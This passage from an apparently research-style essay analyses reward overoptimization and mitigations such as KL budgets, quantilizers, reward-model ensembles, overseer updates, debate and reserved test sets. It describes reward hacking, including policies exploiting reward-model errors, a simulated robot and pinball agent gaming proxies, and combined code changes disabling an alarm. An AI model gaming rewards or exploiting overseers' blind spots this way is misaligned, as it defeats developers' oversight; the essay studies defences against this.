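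The bound is therefore strong evidence about preferences made up of many unrelated details, but weak evidence about preferences that a few broad categories describe well. Human preferences probably contain some of both. The theorem also assumes that preferences are unrelated to which outcomes are attainable.

The definition of catastrophe also relies on an assumption. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) call an earlier definition based on an agent with an unrelated goal "problematic" because it depends on what such an agent would actually achieve. They now compare performance with a *baseline value*, the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent, and an *orthogonal value*, the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. In Minecraft, such a course of events could produce a world of randomly chosen blocks,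 without the city a player has built.

Performance is η-catastrophic if it falls at least a fraction η of the way from the baseline to the orthogonal value. If these are 7.8 and 0, as in one example, a half-catastrophic agent achieves 3.9 or less. On this scale, a robot that breaks a vase causes only a very small loss. The definition also doesn't assume that an agent with an unrelated goal would be dangerous. The information bound from March still uses the earlier kind of reference point.

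### Moderate pressure

The March paper also contains a hopeful result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' law. For any limit on the number of bits the designers can provide, some proxy within that limit performs better than the contemporary value if the optimization pressure λ is low enough. The result requires only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how good they turn out to be.

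The proof uses a very poor proxy, a small multiple of the gold reward plus independent noise. With no pressure, the agent chooses at random among the best uninformed policies. A little pressure makes policies with higher proxy rewards slightly more likely, and on average these have slightly higher gold rewards. If the multiple is 0.1 and the agent chooses between two policies with gold rewards of 0 and 1, the expected gold reward initially rises by 0.025 per unit of λ, so the gain at λ = 0.1 is about 0.0025.

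So some optimization can help even when full optimization would be disastrous. But the theorem shows only that a suitable proxy exists, and the proof uses one whose errors are unrelated to quality. The theorem doesn't show that a particular reward model will help, or how much optimization pressure is too much.

### Conditions on the error

The table shows what each condition on the error implies for the difficulty and damage claims.

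| Condition on the error | Difficulty claim | Damage claim |
|---|---|---|
| Never larger than e | May fail | Holds if e is small, since the loss is at most 2e |
| Independent of quality, with a light tail | Fails, since high scores usually include some error | Holds, and more pressure raises the gold reward |
| Jointly normal with quality | Fails for the same reason | Holds if scores and quality correlate positively on ordinary responses |
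| Independent of quality, with a heavy tail | A KL penalty gives little protection, but training may not find the extreme outputs | Training may gain nothing over the base policy |
| Heavy tail, with the largest errors on the worst outputs | Same as for independent heavy-tailed errors | Fails, and the gold reward can fall to its minimum |
| Omits a feature that competes for resources | Fails, since each small trade raises the score | Depends on how much harm a shortage does |
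| Wrong about which trades are improvements | Fails once the policy reaches a limit | The loss depends on the trades that remain |
| Too little information about many unrelated outcomes | Fails for an agent that can find the best policy | Fails under full pressure, though mild pressure can help |

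## Methods that limit the search or improve the overseer

Developers routinely penalize a policy for moving away from its starting point, and some collect new labels during training. Taken literally, then, premise 4 of the objection, that nothing in ordinary training limits the search or repairs the overseer in time, is false. It is less clear how much these methods help. Those with guarantees protect well while a policy stays close to a base policy that developers trust, but much less well when it moves further away.

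### KL budgets and early stopping

Aouad and colleagues describe limiting divergence from a reference policy as the consensus recipe against overoptimization. Their law suggests a KL budget of about log M for an overseer trained on M comparisons. Marklund and colleagues' result on moderate pressure also supports some limit, since a little optimization can help where full optimization would be disastrous.

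A KL budget, though, guarantees little about rare errors. If a policy is 8.2 nats from its base, it can make an error up to 64% of the time that the base makes once in a million samples. The penalty also applies to both good and bad changes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the penalty doesn't directly address the reward model's errors, and that developers want the policy to move wherever they can be confident of an improvement.

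Early stopping is meant to end the search when the gold reward peaks, but developers of a real product need a second, better overseer to find the peak. Huang, Block and colleagues add that for best-of-n it may be impossible to know at what n the gold reward starts to fall, especially for an individual prompt.

### Quantilizers

A stricter limit applies to each output separately. Jessica Taylor proposed a system with such a limit, the *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer ranks a base policy's outputs by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1%, a developer could draw 10,000 responses, keep the 100 with the highest scores and return one of them at random.

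Let π₀(y) be the base policy's probability of producing output y, and let c(y) be the harm that y does without the overseer noticing. The only requirement is that c(y) is never negative.

1. The quantilizer gives y with probability at most π₀(y)/q, because it drops everything outside the top fraction and scales up the rest by 1/q.
2. Its expected harm, Σ π(y)c(y), is therefore at most Σ π₀(y)c(y)/q, which is 1/q times the base policy's expected harm.

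If the base policy's responses do 2 cents' worth of unnoticed harm on average, a 1% quantilizer's responses do at most $2 worth on average. This limit holds even if developers don't know what the harm is or why the overseer misses it.

According to MIRI, no other strategy with this guarantee gets a higher expected score. The guarantee would fail if a policy multiplied any output's probability by more than 1/q, because all the harm might lie in that output. Within that limit, a policy scores highest by multiplying the probabilities of the best-scoring outputs by the full 1/q.

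A 1% quantilizer has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from its base policy. If the base policy makes an error one time in a million, the quantilizer makes it at most 0.01% of the time, but an arbitrary policy with the same KL divergence could make it 38% of the time. Best-of-100 also never makes a response more than 100 times as likely as it is under the base policy, so the same bound on harm applies, and its responses rank almost as high on average (0.990, against 0.995 for the quantilizer). Developers therefore already get most of this protection from best-of-n with a small n, but not from reinforcement learning.

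The guarantee limits harm only relative to the base policy, and it weakens over long tasks. Suppose an agent makes ten decisions and picks each from the top 10% of options. If each decision does separate harm, the total is still at most ten times the base policy's. But the harm may come from a particular combination of decisions, such as ten small code changes that together disable an alarm. The agent can be up to 10¹⁰ times more likely to produce that combination than the base policy is. Picking from the top 10% of whole plans instead reduces the factor to ten, but the overseer then has to score whole plans.

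MIRI lists repeated games among quantilization's weaknesses, along with situations where ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, added the condition that the overseer must not underrate good outputs by too much. Suppose half of a set of human demonstrations have a hidden value of +1,000 and the other half −1,000. If the overseer ranks the bad half higher, a 50% quantilizer loses 1,000 every time, even though the average value of the demonstrations is zero.

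Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with human demonstrations and a deliberately poor proxy. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward. A reinforcement learning agent leaned forward and fell over. In another, an agent playing pinball for points trapped the ball between two bumpers and left it bouncing there. Quantilizers got a higher true reward than the reinforcement learning agents in all three tasks. But only the 1% quantilizer in the hopping task clearly did better than plain imitation of the demonstrations, and in the other two tasks quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

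A quantilizer therefore restores part of the damage claim, since it limits harm even when nobody knows the overseer's defects. But it can do little that the base policy wouldn't occasionally do anyway.

### Reward-model ensembles

Developers can also limit the search selectively, by lowering scores where the overseer is unreliable. They can look for those places by training several reward models and seeing where they disagree. Suppose five reward models each badly overrate 1% of responses, and an ensemble uses the lowest of the five scores. If the errors are independent, all five models overrate only one response in ten billion, so picking the best of a million responses returns such a response at most 0.01% of the time. If all five overrate the same 1%, the ensemble is no better than a single model.

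In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles of small proxy reward models against a gold model. They scored each response by either the lowest score in the ensemble or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With both methods, the gold reward never fell under best-of-n with up to 12,500 candidates. With the plain average, it fell when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Reinforcement learning needed a small KL penalty as well as the ensemble to avoid a decline.

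Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results with human preference data. For each of three tasks and three model sizes, they trained 25 reward models, starting from five pretraining runs that differed only in random seed. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. Yet in the two tasks with preference data, models from different pretraining runs disagreed about the best of 16 responses more than half the time.

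Best-of-n selection worked better with an ensemble of five reward models than with a single one. When a single reward model selected summaries of Reddit posts, a larger reward model scored the selected summary above one from the base policy 85.3% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run and 90% for one whose members were pretrained separately.

The ensembles failed where their members shared an error. About 8% of responses in the preference data for a helpful assistant were lists, but after reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half were. Summaries and their longest copied passages doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid false statements. All five members gave these changes high scores, so there was no disagreement to penalize.

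Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models in an ensemble disagree about borderline cases resembling their training data, but may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction on cases far from it. Optimization moves the policy towards those distant cases. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews variants of ensembling that need less compute, such as averaging the parameters of several reward models, and cites work on the importance of diverse reward signals.

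Like an ensemble of reward models, the repair for sabotaged hash functions combines several components and depends on at least one of them being correct and independent. A cryptographer can get that independence by choosing random strings. Reward models, however, learn from similar people and similar text, and a different random seed changes only part of what they learn. Ensembles therefore make errors peculiar to one model harder to exploit, but do little about errors that the training data encourage in every model.

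### Guarantees from coverage

Huang, Block and colleagues asked how well any method could do with a flawed overseer. Their answer depends on *coverage*, C, which compares the base policy with a target policy that developers would like to match. C is the ratio of the target's probability of a response to the base policy's, averaged over the target's responses. A smaller C means better coverage. If the target always gives one good answer that the base policy gives 1% of the time, C is 100.

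Let ε² be the overseer's mean squared error on the base policy's responses. Huang and colleagues proved that every method falls short of the target by at least ¼√(Cε²) in some cases. If C is 100 and the typical error ε is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall in those cases is at least 0.25. More computation can't remove it, because the overseer lacks the necessary information.

They also designed a method that matches this limit up to a constant factor. It multiplies the base policy's probability of each response by a factor that is zero below some score and rises linearly above it. Under a KL penalty, the factor is e^(λr), which rises exponentially with the score r, so a single very high score can outweigh everything else.

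The straight-line rule comes from penalizing the average factor instead of the average of its logarithm, which is what a KL penalty uses. Best-of-10,000 and the policy that errs 64% of the time get the same KL penalty, since both are 8.2 nats from the base policy, but their average factors are about 5,000 and 410,000. If developers limit the average factor to 5,000, an error that the base policy makes once in a million outputs can make up at most √(5,000/1,000,000), or 7%, of the new policy's outputs.

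Unlike the guarantee for best-of-n, this guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of candidates grows. Even with the best choice of n, best-of-n can lose an amount proportional to ε^(2/3) instead of ε. For ε = 0.001, ignoring constants, that is a loss of 0.01 instead of 0.001.

The measured gains were modest. On school mathematics problems, with the weakest of four reward models, best-of-8,192 lowered a small model's accuracy by 5.6%, while the new method left it about 0.9% above the base policy. With the two largest reward models, best-of-n did about as well as the new method or slightly better. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because every task had answers that were either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that best-of-n is close to optimal for such tasks.

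This result is closer to what developers need than the localization argument, because it bounds the loss with the real, flawed overseer. Developers can estimate ε² by having experts grade a sample of the base policy's responses, though a small sample could miss rare, large errors. But the best penalty strength depends on both C and ε, and developers may know neither. The bound is also useless for ambitious targets. If one in a billion of the base policy's responses is good, C is a billion, and ε would have to be below about 0.00003 for the bound to be informative.

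### Updating the overseer during training

Developers can also correct the overseer's errors as training exposes them. They pause training, ask people to compare the current policy's responses, and refit the reward model to the new comparisons.

The selection process in premise 2 makes rare errors common, which also makes them easy to notice. Ruling out an error that occurs in one in a million of the base policy's responses takes about three million checks. Once training has made the error appear in 5% of responses, a sample of 100 includes at least one example more than 99% of the time.

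Correcting the reward model with new human labels works only if people recognize the errors. The evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues accepted more wrong programs after training than before, so new labels from them would have trained the reward model to keep rewarding those programs. The method also comes too late for errors that do serious harm the first time. And fixing one error can leave others in place. When researchers corrected a reward for written critiques that had encouraged too many points, longer training led to repeated critiques instead.

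Retraining a reward model at every step takes a lot of computation, so Huang, Xia and colleagues proposed R2M, which updates only a small part of the model after each step. R2M also gives the reward model access to the policy's internal activations, the numbers that the policy computes while processing a response. The reward model's accuracy on test comparisons rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and to 78.6% with another. An 8-billion-parameter policy's win rate on a chat benchmark rose from 30.2% to 38.2%.

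R2M uses no new human labels. For each prompt, it treats the response that the reward model scored highest as the winner and the one it scored lowest as the loser. If the reward model overrates apologies, the winner will usually contain an apology, and the update will reinforce the error. In a comparison in the same paper, updating the reward model on its own labels without the activations raised the chat win rate by only 1.6 points and lowered the summary win rate from 75.3% to 66.9%, so most of R2M's improvement seems to come from the activations. The accuracy figures come from a fixed test set, so they don't show how well the updated reward model judges the responses that training has changed most.

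Debate adds a second searcher, debater B, which is rewarded for exposing errors in debater A's argument, so the same kind of optimization that finds persuasive false claims is also used to look for rebuttals. Tricks that both debaters can use tend to cancel out. If a confident tone sways the judge, for example, both will learn to sound confident and neither will gain from it. When a trick works only for the false side, B helps only if it can find the flaw and the judge can recognize the flaw once B points it out. Training also rewards B for exploiting the judge's errors, since B can win by persuading the judge that a sound argument is flawed. The theorems about debate leave out this last danger because they assume the judge is always right about the questions it decides.

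Whether repairs to the overseer keep up with the search depends mostly on who supplies the corrections. Fresh labels from people who can tell good work from bad can keep up with common errors. Self-generated labels can't be relied on to do so, and debate still depends on the judge.

### Overseers kept out of training

Developers can reserve one overseer for checking and never train on its scores. For example, experts might answer 1,000 test questions, and developers could use the results to decide when to stop training or which model to release. The check gradually loses its value because later decisions depend on earlier results.

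Suppose the correct answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions are coin tosses, so no program's true accuracy can exceed 50%. A developer submits 1,000 programs that guess at random and learns only whether each one scored above 50%. The developer reverses the answers of every program that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote of all 1,000 on each question. The combined program gets about 79% on the original questions and 50% on new ones. With only 100 programs, it would get about 60% on the original questions.

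Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, point to competitions on the data-science site Kaggle, where participants repeatedly submit programs and see how each one scores on a fixed test set. At the end, the organizers score the programs on an unused second set and often find that programs had overfitted to the first. Dwork and colleagues worked out how many questions an analyst can answer from n examples to within a fixed margin of error.

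| Use of the check | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| All questions chosen in advance | Exponential in n |
| Later questions depend on earlier answers, which are exact | About n |
| The same, with random noise added to each answer | About n² |
| The same, with unrestricted computing time | Nearly exponential in n |

These are growth rates, and the actual numbers depend heavily on the margin of error. Noise helps because it hides the effect of any single example, so developers learn very little about the peculiarities of the sample but can still learn how well a model does in general. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, any method that answers more than about n² such questions needs computing time that grows exponentially with the complexity of the data.

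Dwork and colleagues compare the effect of such noise to drawing the data after all decisions are final. Choosing a salt after the attacker has prepared protects a hash function in a similar way.

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, showed that a check on n examples overstates the chosen model's performance by at most σ√(2I/n) on average. Here I is the information, in nats, that the choice of model contains about the chance errors in the check, and σ describes how much individual grades vary. Smith (2017), in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, reviews results based on the same idea, that limiting the information earlier analyses reveal limits the bias in later ones.

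For pass-or-fail grades, σ is at most 0.5. Choosing the best of 20 saved versions of a model uses at most log 20, or 3 nats, so a check on 1,000 examples overstates that version's performance by at most 3.9 percentage points. A hundred yes-or-no answers can reveal 69 nats, which raises the limit to 19 points, and 1,000 answers raise it to 59. Developers can therefore safely use a reserved check for early stopping, but training on it would quickly make it unreliable.

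Russo and Zou also analyzed the quantilizer's rule of picking at random from the top-scoring options. If the scores of 10,000 options are pure noise with standard deviation σ, the highest score overstates its option's value by at most 4.3σ on average. Picking at random from the top 100 lowers this bound to 3.0σ, because the choice depends less on the noise.

All these results concern chance errors in a sample. They don't help if the experts who graded the sample share a mistaken view, or if the reserved overseer makes the same mistakes as the one used in training. Eisenstein and colleagues saw the second problem when they judged their policies with two models, a large reward model trained on the same preference data as the overseers and a general language model not trained on those data. They found more reward hacking with the general model. A reserved overseer therefore has to be independent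 of the training overseer as well as rarely used.

### Cryptographic remedies

When researchers find weaknesses in a hash function, cryptographers can replace it. A server that signs software updates can switch from SHA-1 to SHA-256, because the weaknesses of SHA-1 never affected the server's own program. But a policy keeps what it learned from a flawed overseer. If developers correct a reward model that overrated apologies, the policy still apologizes too much, and they have to train it further or go back to an earlier version. Further training removes only the habits that the new overseer scores correctly.

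Cryptographers also had more time. More than a decade passed between the first theoretical attack on SHA-1 and the first collision, and well-tested replacements were available. In reinforcement learning, a policy can find and exploit an overseer's error within a single training run.

Designers can also prepare for a defect by choosing a scheme in which it does little damage. In the encryption scheme that Leurent and Nguyen studied, a small change stopped collisions from exposing the master key. Developers can similarly use a model where its mistakes are easy to reverse, for instance by having a coding agent work on a copy of the software. The cryptographers knew they were preparing for collisions and could trace their effects through the scheme, whereas an overseer can be wrong in many more ways, and developers may not know which matter.
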